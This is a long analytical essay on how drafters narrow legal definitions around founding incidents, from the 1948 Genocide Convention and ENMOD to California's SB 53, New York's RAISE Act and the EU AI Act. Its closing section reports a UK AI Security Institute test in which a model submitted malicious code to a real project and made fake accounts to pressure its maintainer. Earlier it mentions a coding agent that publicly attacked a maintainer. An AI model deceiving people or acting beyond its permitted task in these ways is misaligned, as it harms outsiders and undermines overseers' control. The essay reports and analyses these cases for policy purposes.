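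Lemkin also wanted to close a gap left by the Nuremberg trial of Nazi leaders. Schabas explains in *Nuremberg and the Drafting of the Genocide Convention* that the judges could punish *crimes against humanity*, such as the extermination or persecution of civilians, only if the crimes were connected with the war. They therefore convicted nobody for the persecution of Jews in Germany before 1939. The limit matches the founding incident, but the drafters of the tribunal's charter chose it knowingly. Robert Jackson, the American negotiator, told them that governments do not ordinarily interfere in how another state treats its own citizens. He mentioned "regrettable circumstances" in the United States, where minorities were sometimes treated unfairly.

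Lemkin persuaded Cuba, India and Panama to sponsor a resolution. The resulting text, the UN General Assembly's *The Crime of Genocide* (December 1946), refers to the destruction of "racial, religious, political and other groups". UN officials, advised by Lemkin and two other experts, then drafted a convention that covered physical, biological and cultural genocide. One of the experts called the draft a "maximum programme" from which governments could choose. The drafters therefore had a broader definition in writing before they began to narrow it.

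The final text protects only national, ethnical, racial and religious groups. Article II lists five acts that count as genocide when committed with intent to destroy such a group, in whole or in part, "as such": killing members of the group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing destructive conditions of life, preventing births, and forcibly transferring children to another group. The United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* calls the definition "a much-reduced version" of the officials' draft.

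### What the delegates voted on

Most of the cutting took place in the Sixth Committee, the General Assembly's legal committee, in late 1948. The final vote below was in the full Assembly.

| Proposal | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the acts only as examples (Soviet Union) | 6 | 30 | 2 |
| Cover harm done with narcotics (China) | 10 | 17 | 13 |
| Add "or mental" to bodily harm (India) | 14 | 10 | 14 |
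| Add "disease or a weakening" of the group (Uruguay) | 6 | 21 | 9 |
| Leave out cultural genocide | 25 | 16 | 4 |
| Remove political groups | 22 | 6 | 12 |
| Restore cultural genocide (Soviet Union) | 14 | 31 | 10 |

The committee had at first included political groups, by 29 votes to 3. According to the New Zealand government's report on the session, Eastern European and some Latin American states objected that political groups were less stable and homogeneous than the other groups, and that protecting them would hamper governments in dealing with subversive movements. The United States had been the main supporter of including them, but later asked the committee to remove them because many states would otherwise reject the treaty. According to the United Nations (1948) record, the American delegate said the removal was meant to win unanimous approval and called the text "the best possible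 compromise". The Soviet Union had abstained on the removal anyway, which surprised the Americans.

The Soviet Union, Poland and Pakistan wanted the treaty to cover cultural genocide. Pakistan's proposal, in the United Nations' *Amendment to article III of the draft Convention* (1948), included forced conversions and the destruction of places of worship. France replied that such a provision would invite political interference in states' domestic affairs, and many delegates thought that the treatment of minorities belonged under human rights. *Cultural Genocide and Key International Instruments* (2012) attributes the opposition of Australia, Canada, Sweden and the United States to fear of prosecution for their own conduct.

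One part of the idea of cultural genocide survived in the Convention. Greece proposed adding the forced transfer of children, and it became the fifth act. The rest of the idea has no force under the Convention, though people still use the term "cultural genocide". Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, for example, concluded in 2015 that the country's residential schools for Indigenous children had been part of a cultural genocide. *Cultural Genocide* (Akhavan, 2016) asks whether the phrase is a legal label or a "mourning metaphor".

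The founding incident doesn't explain why culture and political groups were excluded, though some delegates did appeal to it. According to the United Nations record, one of them warned an earlier drafting committee against covering too wide a field and pointed out that the massacre of Jews had prompted the Assembly's resolution. But Byelorussia told the full Assembly that destroying cultural centres had been an essential part of Nazi activity, and the Nazis had also imprisoned and killed large numbers of communists and social democrats. If the delegates had simply based the definition on what the Nazis did, they would have kept both culture and political groups. The answer to the second of the four questions, whether the limiting feature comes from the incident, is therefore no for both exclusions.

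### Trying to look beyond the Nazis

According to the United Nations record of 22 October 1948, two delegations tried to keep the definition of genocide from being limited to the Nazis' crimes. One was the Soviet Union, whose delegate Platon Morozov said nobody could foresee what forms of genocide criminals might devise. His amendment therefore listed the acts the Nazis had committed most often, but only as examples. Peru thought the words "for example" were too vague, and Cuba did not want to extend the Convention too far. New Zealand argued in the wider debate that most legal codes require a precise definition of a crime.

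These are independent reasons for a closed list, and the fair-warning argument supports them. However, the vote of 30 to 6 does not measure opinion on the list alone, because the Soviet amendment also required a motive of race, nationality or religion, a requirement the committee had already rejected.

A second atrocity, unlike the Holocaust, widened the text before anyone signed it. China's delegate, Ti-tsun Li, said that Japan had committed genocide against Chinese people through narcotics, and that these acts were less "spectacular" than the killings in the gas chambers but just as destructive. Britain replied that mental harm with no effect on physical health could not physically destroy a group. The committee rejected China's amendment but added the words "or mental" at the same meeting, at India's suggestion. China said this had the same effect as its own proposal.

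### Slow destruction in Article II(c)

The third act on the list is deliberately inflicting on a group "conditions of life calculated to bring about its physical destruction". This clause came from another part of the Soviet amendment, which Belgium helped to reword. Morozov explained that the clause did not list particular measures because nobody could provide for all of them. Starving a group to death over several years can therefore be genocide, even if no one carries out a massacre.

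Uruguay also wanted to include measures that caused "disease or a weakening" of the group. India objected that the list should cover only acts likely to destroy the group physically, and the committee agreed. So the drafters discussed slow harm and chose to include slow destruction but exclude lasting damage short of destruction, unless another part of the list applies.

People still tend to look for massacres. Rosenberg (2012), in *Genocide Is a Process, Not an Event*, draws attention to *genocide by attrition*, the gradual destruction of a group through conditions such as hunger, disease and lack of shelter. Rosenberg thinks scholars have neglected the theory of attrition, and connects the process view with prevention. A government that waits for mass killing may miss years in which it could have acted. Justice in Conflict's *To understand Genocide in Gaza and elsewhere, we need to talk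 about* (2025) applies the process view to current conflicts. Since Article II(c) has been in the Convention from the start, any neglect of attrition comes from how people read the text.

The Convention had little effect in court at first. The New York Times' *The Bitter Fight Over the Meaning of ‘Genocide’* (2024) quotes the legal scholar Leila Sadat saying it essentially "sat on a shelf" for 50 years. In 2007, the ICJ gave its first full judgment on a state's responsibility for genocide, in *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro*. The court found that only one of the many atrocities of the 1992–95 war was genocide: the killing of more than 7,000 men and boys around Srebrenica in July 1995. It held that Serbia had not committed the genocide but had failed in its duty to prevent it.

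Bosnia also argued that years of sieges, hunger, detention camps and expulsions formed a pattern that showed an intent to destroy the group. The Court answered that a pattern proves this intent only if it could point only to that intent. It found conclusive evidence that Serb forces deliberately targeted civilians in Sarajevo and other cities, but not that they did so to destroy the group. It left open whether such acts could in principle fall under Article II(c).

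This test is harder to meet when the destruction is slow. An army besieging a city can say it wants the city to surrender, but it is very hard to give another explanation for shooting thousands of prisoners. Still, the text itself requires intent, and a charge this serious calls for strong proof. The judgment is therefore a doubtful example of paradigm-case narrowing, even though the sudden massacre was the only part of Bosnia's case that succeeded.

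The ruling on mosques and libraries is easier to explain, because the judges were respecting a bargain. The Court noted that the Sixth Committee had decided to leave cultural genocide out of the Convention, and said that destroying a group's heritage is not one of the acts in Article II, though it may be evidence of intent.

### The Holocaust as archetype

The historian A. Dirk Moses thinks the Holocaust has distorted how people see other mass killing. In *The Problems of Genocide Need to Be Taken Seriously*, he argues that scholars wrongly separate political destruction of civilians, which serves a practical aim such as military victory, from non-political destruction, which comes from hatred of who the victims are. They modelled the second kind on the Holocaust, which "became the archetype of genocide". As a result, a government that bombs or starves civilians to win a war seems to be doing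 something quite different from genocide.

Moses's book *The Problems of Genocide* argues that treating genocide as the "crime of crimes" blinds people to civilian deaths from bombing, drone strikes, blockades and sanctions. It attributes much of this violence to the pursuit of *permanent security*, in which a state tries to remove future threats as well as present ones. *Genocide as a Category Mistake* (Moses, 2023) adds that people are less shocked by mass violence when they do not see it as genocide.

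The drafting record partly supports Moses. The committee refused to list motives, so the Convention does not expressly require hatred. However, the words "as such" were a compromise on this point, and lawyers still dispute how far they preserve a role for motive. Moses also thinks genocide is the wrong category for protecting civilians, so he is not asking judges to read Article II more widely, and a wider definition would not meet his objection.

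Schabas defends the narrow definition, arguing that states could agree on a convention in 1948 only because of it, and that the law on crimes against humanity now covers the atrocities it leaves out. The UN officials who assisted the drafters also favored a narrow definition, because they thought genocide was particularly grave and deserved special treatment. A definition that included much less serious abuses might have weakened an accusation of genocide.

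Schabas agrees that people now treat "crimes against humanity" as a second-best label, but thinks they are wrong to. French courts tried Klaus Barbie, Paul Touvier and Maurice Papon for crimes against humanity in cases connected with the Holocaust, and Schabas recalls no complaints that the charge played down what had happened. If he is right, the 1948 text did not make the ranking Moses describes inevitable.

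The defence works better for recent trials of individuals than for earlier atrocities. In 1965 and 1966 the Indonesian army and its allies killed hundreds of thousands of people whom they accused of being communists. The Genocide Convention did not protect political groups, and it was unclear whether crimes against humanity applied without a link to war. An international tribunal held in 1995 that no such link was needed, and the Rome Statute confirmed this in 1998. States kept the old definition of genocide in that treaty, in Schabas's phrase, "as if it were a monument".

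A gap also remains when one state sues another. The ICJ had jurisdiction over Bosnia's case only under the Genocide Convention, so it could not decide whether Serbia was responsible for crimes against humanity. There is still no comparable convention on those crimes. The defence that another rule covers the excluded cases therefore holds only to the extent that the other rule can be enforced.

### Cloud seeding over Vietnam

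The *ENMOD Convention*, which restricts the hostile use of environmental modification techniques, shows how a bargain can leave it doubtful whether a treaty covers even the incident that prompted it. From 1967 to 1972, in Operation Popeye, the US Air Force secretly seeded clouds over Vietnam and Laos to lengthen the monsoon and flood the roads that enemy forces used. Chatham House's *Geoengineering* (2022) reports that ethical concerns about the operation led the two superpowers to negotiate the treaty.

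The United States renounced hostile climate modification in July 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Environmental Modification Convention*. The Soviet Union raised the subject at the UN in 1974, and the two governments presented identical drafts the next year. Other states negotiated changes in 1976, and the General Assembly endorsed the revised text that December by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions.

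Article I bans the hostile use of these techniques if they have "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" and are the means of destroying, damaging or injuring another party. An accompanying understanding, which the Federation of American Scientists describes, defines the three terms:

- *Widespread* effects cover an area of several hundred square kilometres.
- *Long-lasting* effects continue for months, or about a season.
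- *Severe* effects seriously or significantly disrupt or harm human life, natural and economic resources or other assets.

Chatham House stresses that the word "or" means any one of the three is enough. Additional Protocol I, by contrast, covers environmental damage only if it is widespread, long-term *and* severe.

Operation Popeye would probably have met the threshold if the seeding worked. The aircraft flew over parts of several countries, so the affected area could easily have exceeded several hundred square kilometres. Duration is less clear, because the programme ran for years but aimed to extend each monsoon by only a month or so. On severity, Mandala Projects' *Rain-Making, International Disputes, and Creation of an Event Registry* mentions catastrophic floods in 1971 that people attributed to the seeding.

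But it is unclear whether the seeding had much effect. Medic in the Green Time's *Operation Popeye* (2015) reports that scientists could not distinguish any extra rain from a normal monsoon, and that they considered an official estimate of up to 30 percent more rain a guess. Neither source is strong enough to settle this. An accuser would also have to show that the rain was a means of destruction, damage or injury, and a muddy road might not count. If the treaty had covered only effects that were widespread, long-lasting and severe, instead of any one of the three, the operation would very likely have fallen outside it.

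Schauer and Zeckhauser doubted that a legislature would ever respond to a famous event with a law that failed to deal with it. ENMOD comes close to being such a law, perhaps because the state responsible for the event helped write the treaty. Paradigm-case narrowing takes the threshold from the first incident, so that incident should clearly meet it. A threshold that the first incident may not meet is better evidence of bargaining.

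Other governments could see the problem. Mexico objected that the threshold appeared to permit hostile uses with smaller effects. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* notes efforts to clarify or remove the restrictive words, but those words remain in the treaty. *A Sleeping Giant* (2024) observes that lawyers have often considered the threshold extremely high.

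### What the drafting record can prove

The best evidence of a bargain is a record that someone raised the wider case and the drafters rejected it because they did not want the rule to cover it. There is clear evidence of this kind for political groups and cultural genocide. An oversight is more likely if nobody mentioned the wider case and the words that exclude it describe the founding incident. If the drafters discussed a case and included it, as they did with destructive conditions of life, a bargain cannot justify a later reading that leaves it out.

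The reasons behind a vote matter as well as the result. Egypt's delegate thought China's amendment was unnecessary because "physical integrity" already included mental integrity. Someone who saw only the vote of 17 to 10 might conclude that the committee had decided to exclude mental harm, but it added mental harm to the text soon afterwards. Successive versions of a bill can provide similar evidence, as with the amendments that narrowed California's AI law.

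Silence is harder to interpret than an explicit rejection. A delegate may notice a gap and say nothing because it suits their government, and the most important talks may take place in private. Even a rejection settles only what the drafters considered. The delegates of 1948 refused to protect political groups, but they did not decide how to treat every method people might later invent for destroying a group.

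A narrow definition can be both an oversight and a bargain. In 1948 no government would defend mass extermination, so the negotiators could agree to prohibit it while bargaining over everything else. A vivid incident makes it easier for governments that want a narrow rule to limit the definition to similar cases, particularly if other delegates already assume those cases are typical.

The difference affects what a court can properly do. If the drafters overlooked a case, judges can often rely on the treaty's purpose to interpret its general words as covering that case. If the drafters openly rejected the case, judges who include it are undoing a decision that some states may have required before joining. The critics may still be right that the bargain was bad, but they would then need to persuade governments to amend the treaty or write another.

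## Which AI harms do current legal definitions leave out?

Legislators are already bargaining over definitions of AI harm. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It applies to developers of *frontier models*, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing *catastrophic risks*, and every frontier developer must report *critical safety incidents* to the state. People who draft red lines will look for existing definitions to borrow, even from laws like SB 53 that don't ban any AI behaviour and so aren't red lines themselves. New York has already borrowed California's definitions.

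### "A single incident"

Counsel Stack reproduces the Act's definitions. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damaged or lost property. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of these things:

- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
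- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition does not require physical damage or a state attacker. Property can be intangible, so emptied bank accounts should count, although a fall in share prices does not. The words "single incident" are more restrictive. Suppose an AI system acting on its own steals $2,000 from each of 600,000 people over two years. The $1.2 billion total exceeds the threshold only if the thefts count as one incident. The Act does not define "incident", so they could be counted together or separately.

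The drafting history favours the narrow reading. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analysis gave the bill's wording as a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". A two-year fraud is plainly a scheme, but by September legislators had removed "scheme" and "course of conduct". The committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025) explains that legislators had narrowed the bill in several ways to meet opponents' concerns. It mentions narrower definitions in general, but does not say who wanted these words removed.

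Lowering the threshold for deaths and injuries from 100 people to 50 broadened the definition. But legislators also replaced a text that covered accumulating harm with one that did not clearly cover it. This looks more like a compromise than an oversight, and a judge who read "incident" to include a whole course of conduct would be restoring words that the legislature removed.

California's previous bill defined harm more broadly. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, had no single-incident requirement. It expressly included a "series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure, and its list of critical harms ended with other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity. A lawyer could use *ejusdem generis* to limit that last phrase to harms like those listed before it, but victims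 of an unlisted harm could at least have argued that the phrase covered it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, mainly because it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. As the committee quotes his veto message, he did not object that the definition of harm was too broad.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went through a similar change. An early version published by the New York State Senate covered "critical harm" to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, without requiring the harm to come from a single incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments, the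 New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, that copy California's definitions almost word for word. They take effect on 1 January 2027, so the Act is not yet in force.

The versions also differ in how they treat stolen *model weights*, the numbers that determine what a model does. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

| Text | Must the harm come from one incident? | Is weight theft an incident before anyone is hurt? |
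|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | No | Yes, if it demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm |
| SB 53, July 2025 | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | Yes |
| SB 53, as enacted | Yes | No |
| RAISE, early version | No | Yes, if it is evidence of a higher risk of critical harm |
| RAISE, as amended | Yes | No |

The need to be specific is a good reason to narrow a law that carries penalties. It supports listing three kinds of conduct, but it is a much weaker reason for requiring a "single incident". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved how to tell when one AI incident ends and another begins, and how to count harm that one model spreads across many people. If researchers can't say what one incident is, "single incident" doesn't give a company a much clearer warning than "course of conduct" would.

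California's provision for updating the Act may not broaden its definition of catastrophic risk. Each year, the state's technology department must recommend changes to the definitions of frontier models and their developers, but it need not do so for catastrophic risk. New York's new AI office can recommend changes to any part of the state's Act and can consider adding reporting requirements through regulations.

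### A disaster nobody had seen

No AI catastrophe prompted these laws. Newsom wrote in his veto message that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. The committee justified SB 53 by what models might do, such as help a user make an unknown pathogen, or write malware and find a way to get it into a network. Much of its evidence came from experiments. In one classroom exercise, students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. In another experiment, researchers altered a drug-design system to reward toxicity, and it generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents in six hours.

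Most of the thresholds are therefore based on imagined disasters, not a past AI incident. Imagined disasters have incidental features too. Someone who imagines a released pathogen or a crippled power grid pictures an event with a date, many victims and a model that investigators can identify. Legislators could easily write those features into a definition without asking whether they are necessary for the law's purpose.

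The committee's analysis also discusses slower harms, including chatbots that change people's opinions, companies that market "AI friends", and the loss of jobs. It says that deepfakes, bias and privacy violations have already affected people, while loss of control and widespread harm by malicious actors are less established. SB 53 mainly addresses the less established group. An expert working group that Newsom set up after the veto had advised policymakers to concentrate on risks beyond those of earlier technology such as search engines. That advice is an independent reason for choosing the three kinds of conduct, but it doesn't explain why the damage must come from one incident, since a new kind of harm can also build up slowly.

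The working group even used a slow harm to argue for disclosure. It compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and hid it. Smokers die one at a time over decades, so a cigarette disclosure law that covered only deaths from a single incident would have missed nearly all of them.

Judged by the four questions, the single-incident limit in SB 53 is a doubtful case of narrowing. The limit matches the imagined disasters, but the drafters had already written a wider version with those same disasters in mind, so it probably came from the negotiations. New York took its limit from California's text, but the New York legislature declared that incident reports should keep the authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks". An ongoing risk may never produce a single incident large enough to count.

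### "Serious incident" in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets a lower bar for reporting. Sidhu and colleagues quote the definition of a *serious incident* in Article 3(49). It covers any "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that causes one of four results, even indirectly:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
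- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under the EU AI Act, a single death is enough to make an incident reportable, and there is no minimum financial loss. Article 73 gives the company between two and fifteen days to report, depending on the result. The definition generally does not cover near misses, in which a system almost causes harm. It also depends on the word "incident", which could limit its scope as "accident" does in the Warsaw Convention. A companion chatbot that makes people dependent on it may be working as its developer intended, as the aircraft's pressure system was in *Saks*. A user's suicide could be reportable, but a small decline in the mental health of a million users might not be, because nobody could identify a specific incident.

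Other definitions show that drafters have a choice. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses a definition that covers "an event, circumstance or series of events", which suits gradual harm better. AIAAIC, a public database of AI incidents and controversies, defines an incident as a "sudden" event. That definition is not law, but a treaty drafter who used the database as a guide to AI harm would find mostly sudden cases.

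The AI Act does recognise gradual harm elsewhere. Article 5 bans certain AI systems that manipulate people or exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability. According to Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, the relevant harm includes "harms that may be accumulated over time". A recital can guide interpretation but does not create duties of its own.

A regulator might argue that "harm" should mean the same thing in the definition of a serious incident as in the bans, since both provisions protect health. A company would reply that the legislators mentioned accumulation when they explained the bans but not in Article 3(49). That is a weak argument about the meaning of "harm", because nobody would expect a recital about bans to explain the reporting rules. It is a stronger argument about the meaning of "incident", which the recital doesn't discuss. So the Act can treat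 gradual harm as a reason to prohibit a system while leaving it unclear whether anyone has to report that harm.

### Ten incidents on paper

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested how well a set of rules would pick out incidents that need an international response. They took ideas from AI law, public health, finance and other fields, and built a flowchart with eight criteria:

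1. Was AI a cause?
2. Is the incident within scope, or does an exclusion such as the one for military systems apply?
3. Is it serious enough to escalate at once, whether or not harm has followed? This covers help with weapons of mass destruction, stolen weights and loss of the developer's control.
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents, so that assessors should consider them together?
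5. Has a recognised type of harm reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale of severity?
6. Does containing it need cooperation across borders?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a wider weakness?

They then worked through ten incidents, nine of them from public records of AI incidents or disclosures and one an alleged terrorist plot:

| Result | Incidents |
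|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored spying with Claude Code; sexualised images made with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; websites that fed propaganda into AI training data |
| Alert | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot; Israeli military targeting systems; an alleged failure by OpenAI to warn the police about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

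The three incidents were discarded for different reasons. Investigators had not confirmed that AI played any part in the ricin plot, and the targeting systems fell under the military exclusion. In the school shooting case, AI might have helped someone detect the danger but had not caused it. An incident could therefore be discarded even if it was serious.

Gomez and colleagues found that their criteria worked well for sudden and severe incidents with a clear chain of events. From the cases that were harder, they drew four patterns that cause rules to miss incidents:

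- **Waiting for harm.** A developer may see a thief copy its model's weights but have no way to see what the thief does next. SB 53 makes the theft reportable only once it results in death or bodily injury. Gomez and colleagues add property damage to that condition, but the definition that governs reports to the state doesn't include it.
- **Counting incidents one at a time.** A rule that looks at each small harm separately never reaches the total. Financial regulators in the EU avoid this by grouping incidents that share a root cause.
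- **Thresholds that are hard to use.** A developer can't easily tell from its own data whether it has breached an obligation that protects fundamental rights. California's numbers are much clearer, but they leave out moderate harm, such as a data breach that causes documented distress among 10,000 people.
- **Looking for events.** Some harms are *standing conditions*, which continue at low severity across a large population and have no clear start or end.

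The last pattern, harm that is continuous and worldwide, is a problem for Gomez and colleagues' own flowchart because the answer to its questions about borders is always yes. Officials must then either treat the harm as a permanent emergency or ignore it. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for abnormal changes in its rate instead.

One example is mental distress among chatbot users. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of a crisis such as psychosis or mania. That is 10,000 times the number of victims SB 53 requires for a catastrophic risk, but the law's definition would not cover it because there is no single incident and the chatbot does none of the three things the law lists. The figure doesn't show how many of these people the chatbot harmed, because some of them would have been ill anyway. A change in the rate over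 time would be better evidence of harm than the total.

This small study should carry limited weight. Gomez and colleagues chose the ten incidents and judged the results themselves, and they accept that other assessors might have decided differently. Nobody had established in advance which incidents ought to be escalated, so the study can't be used to estimate how often the criteria fail. They also ran the incidents through their own flowchart, not the EU and California rules, so they base their claims about those rules on reading the texts.

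The paper reports that the Grok images and the harm to chatbot users were escalated because their combined severity passed the fifth criterion, which requires level 4. This is hard to reconcile with its finding that neither reached level 4 in any category when the assessors used the scale's numerical descriptions. Each scored 3 in several categories, and the scale has no method for adding them up. A strict assessor might therefore have missed both of the diffuse harms that the framework supposedly caught. This supports the paper's general argument that severity scales fit some harms better than others, but it makes the five escalations less impressive.

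### Harm without an incident

The chatbot example is at least measurable. Some researchers worry about slower changes that may be much harder to trace to any product.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could lead to human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. A *decisive* risk, the more familiar kind, is a sudden catastrophe caused by a very advanced system. An *accumulative* risk comes from smaller problems, such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption, that make one another worse and leave societies less able to recover. Eventually, a shock that people could once have survived causes a collapse.

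Accumulative risk would be hard for a rule like SB 53 to handle even if the rule covered the final shock, which might well be a single incident with enough victims to qualify. Officials would be investigating the last of many causes, and the earlier ones, which mattered just as much, might never have been reportable. It is also hard to predict which small harms will combine in this way, so a rule that tried to cover all of them would also cover many ordinary problems.

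In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose power without a final shock. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of this work, each company and government has a reason to rely on it, and people lose some of their bargaining power. Changes in the economy can also affect politics. A company that needs few workers can still spend money on lobbying, and a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to everyone else.

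People could gradually lose influence without any AI system attacking anyone, deceiving its developer or breaking a law. The argument for this scenario is weakest on politics, because while people still had some influence they could vote for taxes, employment rules or limits on AI. Kulveit and colleagues think competition and weakened political institutions could prevent an adequate response, but there is no close historical parallel to settle this. Even someone who finds the argument convincing would struggle to say which act a red line should prohibit.

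*Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma and colleagues, gives some evidence of a related problem in individual conversations. The team, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude for signs that a conversation could distort someone's view of reality or values, or lead them to act against their own values. One example is a user who asks the model to write a personal message and then apparently sends it unchanged. According to Gomez and colleagues, the study mainly found severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than 1 in 1,000 interactions, with a rise between late 2024 and late 2025.

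A rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean 100,000 conversations a day on a service that handled 100 million. But Sharma and colleagues measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They mostly could not see what people did after the conversation, and getting too much help with one message does not mean a person has lost control of their life. The study is better evidence that companies can monitor this kind of harm than of how much has happened.

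The Global Call for AI Red Lines is wider than any of these statutes. It names six areas of risk, which the two main reporting definitions cover unevenly:

| Risk named in the Global Call | "Catastrophic risk" in SB 53 | "Serious incident" in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | Yes, if one incident is large enough | Yes, once someone dies or is seriously harmed |
| Widespread disinformation | No | Only through one of the four results, such as a breach of rights obligations |
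| Large-scale manipulation, including of children | No | If it seriously harms health or breaches rights obligations |
| National and international security | Partly, through weapons and cyberattacks | Partly, through critical infrastructure; the Act excludes military systems |
| Mass unemployment | No | No |
| Systematic human rights violations | No | Yes, if they breach the relevant EU obligations |

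Apart from the first and fourth rows, the Call's concerns are mostly diffuse harms, so the people who campaign for red lines have not limited themselves to sudden disasters. But listing a harm as a concern doesn't mean that it should be prohibited. Mass unemployment, for example, would result from decisions by thousands of employers, most of them lawful, and governments may deal with it better through tax and labour law than through a ban. A gap in the table therefore doesn't prove that a definition is badly drafted. The gaps for disinformation and manipulation are more troubling, because a particular company may have built the system that does the damage.

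### The images made with Grok

One recent ban did follow an AI incident. In late 2025, people began using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexualised images of real people without their consent. Some of the images showed children. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of about 6,700 images an hour at the peak, or around 160,000 a day at that rate. Thousands of users made them without coordinating. A regulator who assessed each image separately would see many moderate harms.

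SB 53 would not have covered this, because the images were not a cyberattack or a weapon, and people had asked for them. In the EU, some of the images may have amounted to a serious incident under the provision on fundamental rights, but EU legislators wanted a clearer rule. The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* reports that they had pressed for a ban since the scandal, and that the European Parliament would not compromise on it. They added the ban to Article 5 of the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*, the ban's three provisions apply from 2 December 2026.

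The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) describes the deal that legislators reached in May. The deal bans putting an AI system on the EU market for the purpose of creating non-consensual intimate content or child sexual abuse material, or without reasonable safety measures to prevent this. The ban also applies to those who deploy such systems. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* adds that the intimate material must be realistic and show identifiable people, and can be images, video, audio or something similar.

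Legislators left several features of the Grok case out of the ban. It isn't limited to chatbots, social networks or still pictures, and these accounts of it mention no minimum number of images or victims. The part about safety measures is especially useful against a harm with many small contributors, because a regulator can look at what the company did to prevent misuse without having to find every user or add up the images. The International Court of Justice took much the same approach to climate change when it judged each state by the care it had taken.

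Other features did become conditions. ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act’s Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* also describes the target as images of "real, identifiable people". The main cases that appear to stay outside this ban are:

- realistic fakes that humiliate someone without being sexual, such as a video of a teacher hitting a pupil
- sexual images of adults that are plainly drawings or cartoons
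- written sexual stories about a named person, unless a court treats text as "similar material"
- images that users manage to make despite a company's reasonable safety measures
- systems that companies in the EU sell abroad.

EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that companies can still export AI systems prohibited in the EU.

Most of these limits are not examples of paradigm-case narrowing. Consent and sexual content are central to why people condemned the images, and a company can't promise that no user will ever defeat its safeguards. Lewis Silkin's *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that both the Council, which represents EU governments, and the Parliament had wanted an exclusion for systems with effective safety measures. The most likely example of narrowing is the word "realistic", which fits the Grok images but leaves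 out crude, recognisable cartoons that can also degrade someone. However, legislators may have wanted to protect satire and art, which would be a reason independent of the Grok incident.

The incident probably influenced which harm legislators banned more than how they defined it. EDRi thinks they rushed the ban and used the wrong process, since Article 112 of the Act already provides for reviews of the list of prohibited practices. A review could have compared sexualised images with other abuses, including the humiliating fakes that the ban omits. It would also have taken longer, and people were already being harmed. Legislators can still review the rest of the list, but without another scandal they may have less reason to do so.

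### An attack during a test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, described a different kind of incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). In July 2026, it was running a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and some safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. According to the institute, no harm resulted.

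SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and the attack doesn't clearly fit any of them. The first requires that someone access, change or steal a model's weights without permission, and that this cause death or injury. The second requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 victims or $1 billion in losses. The third requires a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The institute may have lost control of the model for a time, but nobody was hurt. Even a model that escaped completely would not meet this part of the definition until it injured someone.

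The fourth kind is the only one that doesn't require harm. It covers a model that uses deception against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. In the July test:

- The model used deception, because it created fake accounts.
- It deceived a software maintainer, not Anthropic.
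- It was in an evaluation, although one that tested hacking and was not designed to make it deceive an outsider.
- A willingness to attack real software might show an increased catastrophic risk, but people could reasonably disagree.

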